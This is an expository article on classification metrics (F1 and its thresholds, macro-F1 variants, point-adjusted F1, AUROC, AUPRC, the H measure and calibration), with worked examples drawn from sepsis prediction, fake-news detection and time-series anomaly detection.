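The same holds for choosing among different classifiers. In *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove that optimising any metric that is a ratio of two weighted sums of the four counts is equivalent to minimising a total loss whose weights depend on the best attainable value of the metric. The candidate with the highest F1 on a test set therefore also has the lowest total loss when a false negative is weighted 2/F1 − 1 times as heavily as a false positive. At any other ratio, a different candidate may have a lower loss.

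F1 also makes the right label for a case depend on the other cases in the batch, whereas under the cost rule only the case's own probability matters. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 0.1 probability of being positive. If it is the most likely case in its batch, flagging it raises the expected F1. If it arrives with many cases that each have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same case should go unflagged.

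The half-of-F1 result also applies to a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every case the same probability, equal to the prevalence. Its best F1 is 2 × prevalence / (1 + prevalence). Half of this, the F1-optimal threshold, is always below the prevalence, so maximizing F1 means flagging every case. If the prevalence is 2% and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, flagging no cases would do the least harm.

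### Thresholds tuned on a development set

Teams usually try many thresholds on a development set, a collection of labelled cases kept for tuning, and choose the one with the highest F1. This works even if the scores are not probabilities. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks cases in order of their true probabilities can reach the best F1 with a suitable threshold. A high F1 after tuning is therefore not evidence of calibration. For example, halving every score and the threshold leaves every label unchanged.

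A threshold tuned to maximise F1 stops being the best one when prevalence changes. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated classifiers whose scores stayed the same while prevalence fell from 1% to one in a million. For a classifier with an AUROC of about 0.90, the F1-optimal threshold rose from 0.55 to 0.99. Nikolopoulos then removed defaulters from real consumer loan data until prevalence fell from 6.6% to 0.1%, and the threshold also rose.

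The half-of-F1 result applies to real probabilities, and Nikolopoulos did not recalibrate the scores, so thresholds above 0.5 do not contradict it. Suppose classifier A is calibrated at a prevalence of 2% and then moves to a population with 0.2%. A score of 0.364 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. A's best F1 in this population is at least 0.27, so the F1-optimal threshold is a probability of at least 0.136, or a score of about 0.62. A team that kept the old threshold of 0.364 would flag many cases that lower its F1.

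A small development set can also make a bad threshold look good. Lipton and colleagues analyse a classifier whose scores are pure noise, for which flagging everything is best. If the highest-scoring case in the development set happens to be positive, flagging it alone can produce a higher F1 than flagging everything. The chance of this does not shrink until the set reaches roughly (1 − prevalence)/prevalence² cases, which is 9,900 at a prevalence of 1% and almost a million at 0.1%.

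Tuning the decision threshold has had mixed results on real data. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give both a probability and an explanation. When the task was to decide whether the abstract of a medical paper supports a claim, a threshold tuned on 316 development cases gave a test F1 of 0.853, slightly lower than the 0.860 from the default threshold of 0.5. They attribute this to the small development set, but the evidence is weak, since the precision and recall they report are consistent with a change in the predicted label for just three of the 394 test cases. Tuning helped in two tasks with 7,505 development cases. F1 rose from 0.226 to 0.246 for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, and from 0.322 to 0.361 for death within 90 days.

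The choice of decision threshold can also change which method has the highest F1. On the 30-day task, a majority vote over ten runs of a language model without any further training had an F1 of 0.285, higher than the trained model's, but its AUROC was much lower, at 0.746 against 0.859. Yoon and colleagues attribute the trained model's lower F1 to the threshold, not to a weaker ability to tell patients apart.

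### Two formulas with one name

With more than two classes, researchers often report macro-F1, which gives each class the same weight however rare it is. Opitz points out that two different formulas go by this name. One calculates F1 for each class and averages the scores. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

Macro F1 can be calculated as the average of the classes' F1 scores or as the harmonic mean of their average precision and average recall, and the two results can differ by up to 0.5. For example, suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are spam, and a filter labels everything spam except for 10 ordinary messages. Spam has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.001, while ordinary mail has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.001. Each class has an F1 of 0.002, so the average F1 is also 0.002. But precision and recall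 each average 0.50 across the two classes, so their harmonic mean is 0.50.

With less extreme classifiers, the difference is smaller but can still decide a ranking. Averaged over both classes, F1 is 0.861 for both classifier A and classifier B, but the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall is 0.862 for A and 0.871 for B.

Macro-F1 was the most common metric in Opitz's sample of 42 papers describing shared tasks, but fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for their metric. One team in a 2023 competition reported afterwards that it had trained and validated its model without knowing that the organisers used the other macro-F1 formula.

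Either formula can hide a class on which the classifier is useless. Lipton and colleagues built a system that assigned subject headings to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853, and set a separate threshold for each heading to maximise the average F1. The system then assigned "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 for this heading was 0.0005, so the F1-optimal threshold was only 0.0002, which many articles exceeded. The F1 of a classifier for platypus articles alone would have shown the failure, but one bad heading among 26,853 hardly affects the average. When they instead maximised a single F1 over all the headings pooled, they saw no such oddities.

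### Point-adjusted F1

Time-series anomaly detectors look for faults in a stream of measurements, such as server load or spacecraft telemetry. Each moment counts as one case, and an anomaly is a run of positive cases. For years, researchers scored detectors by an F1 with "point adjustment", which counts a whole anomaly as caught if the detector flags any moment within it. The rationale, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), is that an operator who gets one alert can examine the surrounding data and find the rest.

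This adjustment makes F1 very easy to raise. Suppose a series has 10,000 moments with one anomaly that lasts 1,000 of them, and a program flags 1% of all moments at random. It flags about 10 moments within the anomaly and 90 outside. Its F1 before adjustment is 20/(20 + 90 + 990), or 0.018. With point adjustment, the 10 hits become 1,000 true positives, no misses remain, and F1 rises to 2,000/2,090, or 0.957. Sørbø and Ruocco note that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. In this example, precision would then be 0.10 and F1 would be 0.18.

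*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed in theory and in experiments that random scores can match the best published detectors under point adjustment. The high F1 values that most studies had reported were therefore weak evidence of progress. Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter form of point adjustment, PA%K, which applies only if the detector flags at least K% of the anomaly.

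Researchers have since moved to several other metrics, of which VUS-PR is now the most prominent. It takes the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and averages that area over tolerance zones of different lengths around each anomaly. *RATFM* (2025) omits point-adjusted F1 because it often produces unrealistically high recall, but *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports it, along with plain F1 and a summary of PA%K over all values of K.

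*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests whether the replacement metrics are harder to game. Lyu ran detectors without any skill, such as random noise, on 250 series and checked how often they reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. With a single attempt, they did so on at most 11% of the series under any replacement metric. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, they succeeded on 98% of the series under affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms near an anomaly. That is worse than the roughly 76% under point-adjusted F1. Under VUS-PR they succeeded on 8%, although this rose to 25% on another benchmark.

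The gap between one attempt and 41 is the selection effect from the example of the 100 models, with candidates that differ only by chance. VUS-PR is less prone to this effect because the precision of random alarms stays close to the prevalence, which is usually very low in these data, so choosing the best of many random attempts raises the score only slightly.

VUS-PR's tolerance zones also give credit to random alarms. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that random scores get an average of 0.03 without tolerance zones, but 0.16 with zones of up to 128 moments. Their variant, which chooses a zone for each anomaly and detector by how far the detector outperforms chance, lowers that average to 0.04.

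### Where F1 fits

F1 leaves out true negatives, which makes sense when their number is irrelevant or has no clear definition. F1 comes from information retrieval, where a user wants the relevant documents from a large collection. If a collection holds 25 relevant documents and a search engine returns 20 documents, 15 of them relevant, the search engine's F1 is 30/45, or 0.67. The user doesn't care whether the collection also contains a thousand irrelevant documents or a billion, but with a billion, almost any search engine would have an accuracy of nearly 100%. Similarly, when a program marks the names of people in a text, there is no natural way to count the stretches of text it correctly left unmarked.

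Mao and colleagues also list fraud detection and medical diagnosis among the applications where people prefer metrics like F1 to accuracy because positive cases are rare. That rarity is a good argument against accuracy, but it does not show that F1 weighs the errors correctly. In fraud detection, the true negatives are legitimate payments that went through, and a bank can estimate what it costs to block one.

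Fβ generalises F1 and lets users give recall more weight. The derivation above then yields a threshold of Fβ/(1 + β²), so with β = 2 the threshold is a fifth of the best score instead of half. The implied cost ratio still changes whenever the classifier improves. Lipton and colleagues consider separate precision and recall figures more informative than F1 alone, though they accept that a competition may need a single number to pick a winner. Reporting the two separately would show the difference between classifiers A and B.

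### Informedness and the Matthews coefficient

Informedness is one of two single numbers that critics of F1 often recommend instead, and Vickers, Monti and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP*. For two classes, it is recall minus the false positive rate. It accounts for true negatives, stays the same if the classes swap roles, and averages 0 for any kind of guessing. On a well-known set of language tasks, a program that guessed had an average accuracy of 46% but an average informedness of less than 1%.

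Informedness also does not depend on prevalence, as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same. This is useful for comparing results across data sets, but it hides the share of alarms that are false. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about five in six of classifier A's alarms are false, but its informedness is still 0.79.

Informedness also has a built-in cost ratio. Classifier A scores 0.79 on informedness and B scores 0.60. Among 200 positive and 9,800 negative cases, catching one more positive case raises informedness by 1/200, while one more false alarm lowers it by 1/9,800, so one miss weighs as much as 49 false alarms. For a calibrated classifier, the threshold with the highest informedness equals the prevalence, here 0.02. The cost ratio therefore depends on how rare positive cases are, and that rarity is no more closely tied to the harm of an error than the best classifier's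 F1 is.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true labels. It uses all four counts and does not change if the classes swap roles. MCC is 0.724 for classifier A and 0.740 for B, the opposite ranking to informedness. When true negatives vastly outnumber everything else, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, so it behaves much like F1. In Nikolopoulos's simulation, the MCC-optimal threshold for the classifier with an AUROC of about 0.90 ranged from 0.53 to 0.99 as prevalence fell, almost exactly as the F1-optimal threshold did. Vickers and colleagues add that MCC values from data sets with different class frequencies are not comparable. Opitz proves that an additional error can sometimes raise a classifier's MCC.

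## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

F1, informedness and the Matthews coefficient describe a classifier at one threshold. AUROC covers every threshold, which makes it attractive before anyone has chosen one. It does so using only the order in which the classifier ranks the cases.

### Why rescaling the scores leaves AUROC unchanged

Write s⁺ for the score of a random positive case and s⁻ for that of a random negative case. By definition,

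AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ × P(s⁺ = s⁻).

Replacing every score s with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, does not change the AUROC. Strictly increasing means that a higher input always gives a higher output, so g(s⁺) > g(s⁻) exactly when s⁺ > s⁻, and g(s⁺) = g(s⁻) exactly when s⁺ = s⁻. Both probabilities that determine the AUROC therefore stay the same.

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a patient a probability of 0.3, but a programming error squares all its outputs, so the patient's probability becomes 0.09. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the right threshold for flagging a patient is 1/11, or about 0.091, so this patient goes unflagged despite a 30% risk. The error doesn't change the AUROC, because squaring numbers between 0 and 1 keeps them in the same order. Correcting the error wouldn't change the AUROC either, so a team that tunes for AUROC has no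 incentive to look for it.

The formula contains no threshold either. A hospital could set its threshold so high that the classifier never flags anyone, and the AUROC would not change.

### Two curves with the same area

AUROC doesn't fully describe even the ranking, because ROC curves with different shapes can have the same area under them. Suppose two classifiers, C and D, both have an AUROC of 0.8. C's curve rises vertically to a recall of 0.6 with no false positives, then runs straight to the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything. D's curve runs straight from the origin to a recall of 1 at a false positive rate of 0.4, and stays at 1 from there.

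The area under C's curve is the average of 0.6 and 1, which is 0.80. The area under D's curve is also 0.80, the sum of a triangle of 0.4 × 1 / 2 = 0.20 and a rectangle of 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. But at a false positive rate of 1%, C has a recall of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604, while D's is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025.

The table applies both curves to 10,000 cases, 200 of them positive. A false alarm has a cost of 1, and each classifier uses the threshold that minimizes its total cost.

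| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Positive cases caught with 98 false alarms | 121 | 5 |
| False alarms needed to catch 190 positive cases | 8,575 | 3,724 |
| Lowest total cost if a miss costs 10 false alarms | 800 | 2,000 |
| Lowest total cost if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 8,000 | 3,920 |

C is far better for a security team that can investigate only a few alarms, and D is better for a screening programme that must find nearly every case. The two are equally good when one miss is as bad as 49 false alarms.

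ROC curves often cross. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) points out that people mostly compare similar classifiers, often successive versions of the same one, and that one of two similar curves is unlikely to lie above the other everywhere. He cites a comparison on ten data sets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

If the curves cross, a team does not have to choose just one classifier. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* warns that the classifier with the highest AUROC may be the wrong one for a given set of costs, and proposes a hybrid that uses whichever classifier is best under the current conditions. In the example, the team could toss a coin for each case to decide whether to apply C at its corner (recall 0.6, no false positives) or D at its corner (recall 1, false positive rate 0.4). This gives a recall of 0.8 at a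 false positive rate of 0.2, compared with 0.68 for C alone and 0.50 for D alone at the same rate. The hybrid's AUROC is 0.92.

### Easy negatives and rare positives

A team can raise its AUROC without touching the classifier by testing it on easier cases. Suppose a sepsis model has an AUROC of 0.70 on seriously ill patients. The hospital then adds nine times as many negative cases that are trivial, such as people with a sprained ankle, all of whom score below every septic patient. A random negative case is now trivial with probability 0.9, so

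AUROC = 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.97.

The doctors on the ward notice no difference. At any threshold above the scores of the trivial cases, the model raises the same false alarms about the same patients, and precision, recall and F1 stay the same. F1 doesn't count true negatives, which is an advantage here. The padding also brings models' AUROC scores closer together. A model that reaches 0.80 on the seriously ill patients would score 0.98 overall, only one point more than this model.

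AUROC does not depend on prevalence, because it compares one positive case with one negative case, however many there are of each. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) contrasts it with the error rate, which changes with the class distribution of the test set. Precision also changes with prevalence, as classifier A showed. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has an AUROC of at least 0.89. At a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 cases include 100 positive ones, and the classifier flags 90 of these along with 99 of the 9,900 negative ones. Only 90 of its 189 alarms are right, or 48%. With the same ROC curve, that share would be 91% at a prevalence of 10% and 8% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

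### A fake-news detector with an AUROC of 0.987

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), an audit of fake-news detection, shows several of these effects in a popular collection of about 45,000 articles. All the real news in the collection comes from one news agency, and the fake news comes from other outlets. Verma trained simple linear classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs. On a random test split, the selected classifier had an F1 of 0.991 and an AUROC of 0.9995.

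Verma then trained it on some topics and tested it on others. The AUROC was still 0.987, which gave little sign of a problem, but F1 fell to 0.807. Recall remained high at 0.95, while precision dropped from 0.99 to 0.70, so about 30% of the articles it flagged as fake were genuine.

Much of this drop is due to prevalence. Fake articles made up 46% of the random test split but only 12% of the new one. When Verma removed genuine articles at random until fake articles again made up 46%, F1 rose to 0.943. With the share left at 12%, the best possible threshold gave an F1 of 0.889, but no one could have chosen that threshold in a real deployment without labelled articles on the new topics.

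The ranking did get worse. The share of pairs in which a fake and a genuine article are in the wrong order, which equals 1 minus AUROC, rose from 0.05% to 1.3%, about 25 times as many. At the unchanged threshold, the false positive rate rose from 0.6% to roughly 5.5%. Yet AUROC fell by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Verma prefers average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.9995 to 0.948. Verma attributes this whole fall to worse ranking, but average precision also depends on prevalence, so some of it comes from the smaller share of fake articles.

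DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did much worse on the new topics. Its AUROC was 0.965, but its F1 was 0.259 because it labelled about 80% of all articles fake. The best threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80, so the ranking was mostly intact but the threshold was wrong. Four more training runs gave similar results. In every run, F1 on validation articles from the old topics was above 0.999, so validation did not reveal the problem.

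AUROC did reveal one failure clearly. When Verma applied the classifiers to LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements, their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance. The classifiers had apparently learned to tell publishers apart, which did not help them rank LIAR's true statements above its false ones.

### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a disappointing AUROC in medicine. Epic Systems, a large US vendor of hospital software, built it to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

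At the threshold studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

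The two AUROCs differ largely because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. AUROC was not the problem here, since calculating it for the right outcome showed that the model was weak.

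Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can adjust to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the original on every metric at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

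| Health system | Prevalence of sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% recall (scores run from 0 to 100) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 0.20 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, where the AUROC was 0.85, because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. If it had been as common as in Oregon, MetroHealth's precision would have been about one half. The thresholds also differ widely. MetroHealth's threshold of 35 would catch fewer than 60% of the cases in Michigan, and AUROC does not show this.

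The AUROCs also leave out patients who did not get a reliable score in time. The developer advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of patients with sepsis.

The padding effect may explain part of the variation between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where there are presumably fewer easy negatives. The second version likewise did worse at the two sites that are each a single specialist centre. Wong and colleagues also point to timing, since sepsis that begins before admission seems easier to predict than sepsis that begins on the ward.

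When a model produces a new score every 15 minutes, evaluators must also decide what to count as a case. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated AUROC in two ways for the second version, without local adjustment, on the same 31,951 hospital stays. Counting each stay once, by its highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before onset), gave 0.86. Checking at each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and averaging over the hours, gave 0.62. Precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, or from 6 false alerts per true one to 24. When they also assumed that staff mute further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC was 0.53.

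Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home early and so have less time to set off a false alarm. Counting by prediction does not always give such a low figure, though. In Wong and colleagues' study, it gave between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour horizon. Readers often cannot tell how a single published AUROC relates to the alerts nurses would see. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a review, found that studies reported AUROC more often than any other metric but were inconsistent in reporting precision, false alert rates and recall at a set threshold.

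### Hand's objection and the reply

Hand considers crossing curves a minor problem compared with what AUROC implies about costs. Return to the cost rule, which says to flag a case when its probability of being positive exceeds c = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). Scale the costs so that they add up to 2, which makes a false alarm cost 2c and a miss 2(1 − c). With prevalence π and threshold t, the average cost per case is

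2c × (1 − π) × FPR(t) + 2(1 − c) × π × (1 − recall(t)),

where FPR is the false positive rate. A team that knows c can choose the threshold with the lowest cost. A team that doesn't know c can work out this lowest cost for every possible c and take an average, giving more weight to the values it thinks likely.

Hand showed that AUROC amounts to an average of this kind with a peculiar choice of weights. The weight of each c is how often the classifier itself assigns that probability to a case, once its scores have been turned into real probabilities. To see why, note that the best threshold for a given c is the score at which the real probability of being positive equals c. Averaging over c with these weights is therefore the same as setting the threshold at the score of a random case. The first term of the cost then becomes 2π(1 − π) times the chance that a random negative case outscores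 a random positive one, which is 1 − AUROC. The second term comes to the same amount, and the total is

4π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC).

Suppose the prevalence is 10%. A cautious classifier gives nearly all cases a probability between 5% and 15%, while a bolder one gives nine in ten cases less than 1% and the rest more than 90%. Hand argues that AUROC evaluates the two under different assumptions about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For the cautious classifier, AUROC mostly reflects performance when a miss is 6 to 19 times as bad. For the bolder one, it mostly reflects performance when a miss is at least 99 times as bad, and otherwise when a false alarm is at least nine times as bad as a miss. But the harm of a missed tumour doesn't depend on which classifier is used. Hand calls AUROC incoherent and compares this to measuring people's heights with a ruler whose units depend on the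 person.

Hand's remedy, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights are highest where the two kinds of error are equally serious, which is a doubtful assumption for many medical uses. But Hand urges researchers who know more about how serious each error is to use their own weights.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the derivation but reject the assumption that users always find the best threshold. Many users don't try, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one later. They instead let c take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and set the threshold at the score of a random case, whatever c is. The expected cost is then

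2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2.

The expected cost again falls linearly as AUROC rises, but now the weights are the same for every classifier, so the objection that AUROC is incoherent no longer applies. However, this interpretation assumes an odd user who picks thresholds at random. With balanced classes, even a perfect ranking then has an expected cost of 1/4. For evaluations that assume the best thresholds, Flach and colleagues recommend the area under the cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable cost against c. They consider this area simpler than the H measure.

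Both derivations are correct. Hand's assumes a user who always finds the best threshold, while Flach and colleagues' assumes one who ignores the costs when setting it. Most hospitals are somewhere in between. A hospital that knows the rough range of its costs needs neither average, because it can calculate the total cost over that range directly, as in the table for C and D.

The dispute also doesn't change AUROC's ordinary meaning, the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one. Flach and colleagues stress that this quantity has the same definition for every classifier. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) adds that the charge of incoherence applies only when the label assigned to a case depends on its own score and the threshold, and not on other cases' scores. Under a quota, the label does depend on those scores. Hand shows that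 if staff review the top-scoring fraction of all cases, and every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, average recall is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC, where π is the proportion of positive cases. This reading is coherent, but it gives a ward that reviews 95% of its patients the same weight as one that reviews 5%.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

Many researchers believe the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a better metric than AUROC when positive cases are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this claim in 424 publications. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

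They compared the two metrics by writing both as averages over the scores t of the positive cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [ FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t ]

The division in the second formula makes a false positive count for more near the top of the ranking, where few cases score higher. Suppose a classifier ranks 200 positive and 9,800 negative cases. Swapping a negative case with the positive case directly below it raises AUROC by 1/1,960,000 anywhere in the ranking. If the two cases are at the top, the swap raises average precision by 0.0025, because precision at the first positive case goes from 1/2 to 1 and is averaged over 200 positive cases. If they are in places 1,000 and 1,001, and the positive case is the 190th positive from the top, the swap raises average precision by about 0.000001.

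Swapping a positive case with the negative case ranked just above it usually raises AUPRC more when the pair is higher in the ranking. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this always holds, but there are exceptions. If a ranking begins with ten negatives, ten positives, one negative and one positive, in that order, moving the eleventh positive up one place raises AUPRC more than moving the first positive up one place.

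The choice between AUPRC and AUROC should therefore depend on which errors do the most harm, not on how rare the positive cases are. At a prevalence of 2%, classifiers C and D have equal AUROCs, but C has an AUPRC of 0.62 and D only 0.05. Choosing by AUPRC gives the security team with little time the right classifier, but gives the screening programme the wrong one. McDermott and colleagues likewise recommend AUPRC for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They advise against it where misses are the main danger and recommend AUROC instead. AUROC doesn't favour the top of the ranking, but it doesn't favour the bottom either, where the harmful misses are.

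They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common, because members of these groups are concentrated at the top of the ranking. In a simulation with two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly tried 15 random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the group with 5% prevalence and made it worse in the other. The evidence from four real data sets is weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but AUPRC's bias towards the group with more positive cases grew with the difference in prevalence.

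### Partial AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

A team that knows roughly how many false alarms it can handle can ignore the rest of the ROC curve. Partial AUROC, which dates to work by McClish in 1989, is the area under the curve over a limited range of false positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average recall there. For false positive rates up to 1%, this average is 0.602 for classifier C and 0.0125 for D. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a simpler measure. At 1%, it is 0.604 for C and 0.025 for D, as reported above.

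Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, see a use for partial AUROC even when a team has settled on one threshold. Data shift after deployment, so a model that also does well at neighbouring thresholds is a safer choice. A school may also need two thresholds because it has two interventions with different costs. Partial AUROC averages over a range of false positive rates, which makes it somewhat less erratic than recall at a single rate. With 300 negative cases in the test set, recall at a false positive rate of 1% depends on the scores of the three or four highest-ranking negatives.

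Neither metric measures calibration, because the invariance proof applies to every point on the ROC curve. To rely on either one, the team must also be able to find the threshold that gives the chosen false positive rate in use. In Verma's audit, the same threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.6% on familiar topics and about 5.5% on new ones. A false positive rate is also little help in estimating workload without the prevalence, as the 1% example showed. A ward that can handle ten alerts a day should therefore measure recall at ten alerts a day.

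### AUROC as one metric among several

Baker and colleagues defend AUROC against a 2023 article by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which blamed the metric for bad practice in predicting outcomes such as school dropout and reoffending. They agree with much of the criticism, including the complaint about universal cut-offs for a "good" AUROC, just above which White and colleagues found too many published values. But they argue that most of the faults come from relying on any single metric. Neither AUROC nor accuracy, which the 2023 article used as its standard of comparison, measures calibration. No common metric calculated over everyone at once, including AUROC, reveals that a model works badly for one group of people.

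They also see advantages in AUROC that other metrics lack. It has the same chance level of 0.5 on every data set, and it stays the same when only prevalence changes. It suits teams that plan to set a separate threshold for each group to make decisions fairer, because they need a model that ranks well over a range of thresholds.

Two of their arguments are overstated. They write that AUROC values can be safely compared between data sets, which is true when the data sets differ in prevalence but not when they differ in how hard the cases are. The sprained ankles raised an AUROC from 0.70 to 0.97, and the first Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. They also claim that accuracy, unlike AUROC, has no simple formula for its confidence interval, but accuracy is a proportion, and textbooks give several simple formulas for the confidence interval of a proportion.

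Their practical case for a single number is stronger. A team that must choose one model needs a way to rank the candidates, and several metrics will rarely agree on the winner. Baker and colleagues accept AUROC for this purpose in suitable cases, as long as the team also looks at other metrics. When a deployment depends on the probabilities themselves, they recommend adding a calibration metric.

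## Calibration and how a headline score can hide its loss

QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation study of two million patients in the United Kingdom, NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, whereas QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, use this pair to show that a model with a lower AUROC can be more useful. A health service that chose by AUROC would have treated nearly twice as many men, many of them with a real risk below the threshold.

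### Reliability diagrams, intercept and slope

To draw a reliability diagram, a team sorts cases into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of positive cases in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the stated probabilities are too high. With more than two classes, researchers usually look only at the class the classifier predicts, and plot the share of correct predictions against the probability given to that class, called the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin contains, so a large gap from the diagonal may involve only a handful of cases.

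The calibration intercept and slope reduce the diagram to two numbers. They come from fitting the line

log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the stated probability

where the log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The slope b should be 1. If it is lower, the probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a stated 0.9 corresponds to a real 0.75, and a stated 0.1 to a real 0.25. To check for a general bias, analysts fix the slope at 1 and estimate the intercept a, which should be 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk overall.

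Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 patients from 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In the test, the calibration intercept was −1.04, so the predicted odds were roughly three times too high overall, and the calibration slope was 0.63, so the probabilities were also too extreme. Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would not have proved that the model was well calibrated, because the calibration curve can still bend away from the diagonal.

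### Expected calibration error

ECE is the average distance between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Suppose classifier A gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the 240 cases it flags and 0.0041 to each of the other 9,760. Of the flagged cases, 160 (0.667) are positive, a gap of 0.233 from the stated probability. Of the others, 40 (0.0041) are positive, so there is no gap. The ECE is 240/10,000 × 0.233 = 0.0056. That looks excellent, but the stated probability is far too high for every case the staff will see. When positive cases are rare, easy negatives lower the ECE, much as they inflate the AUROC.

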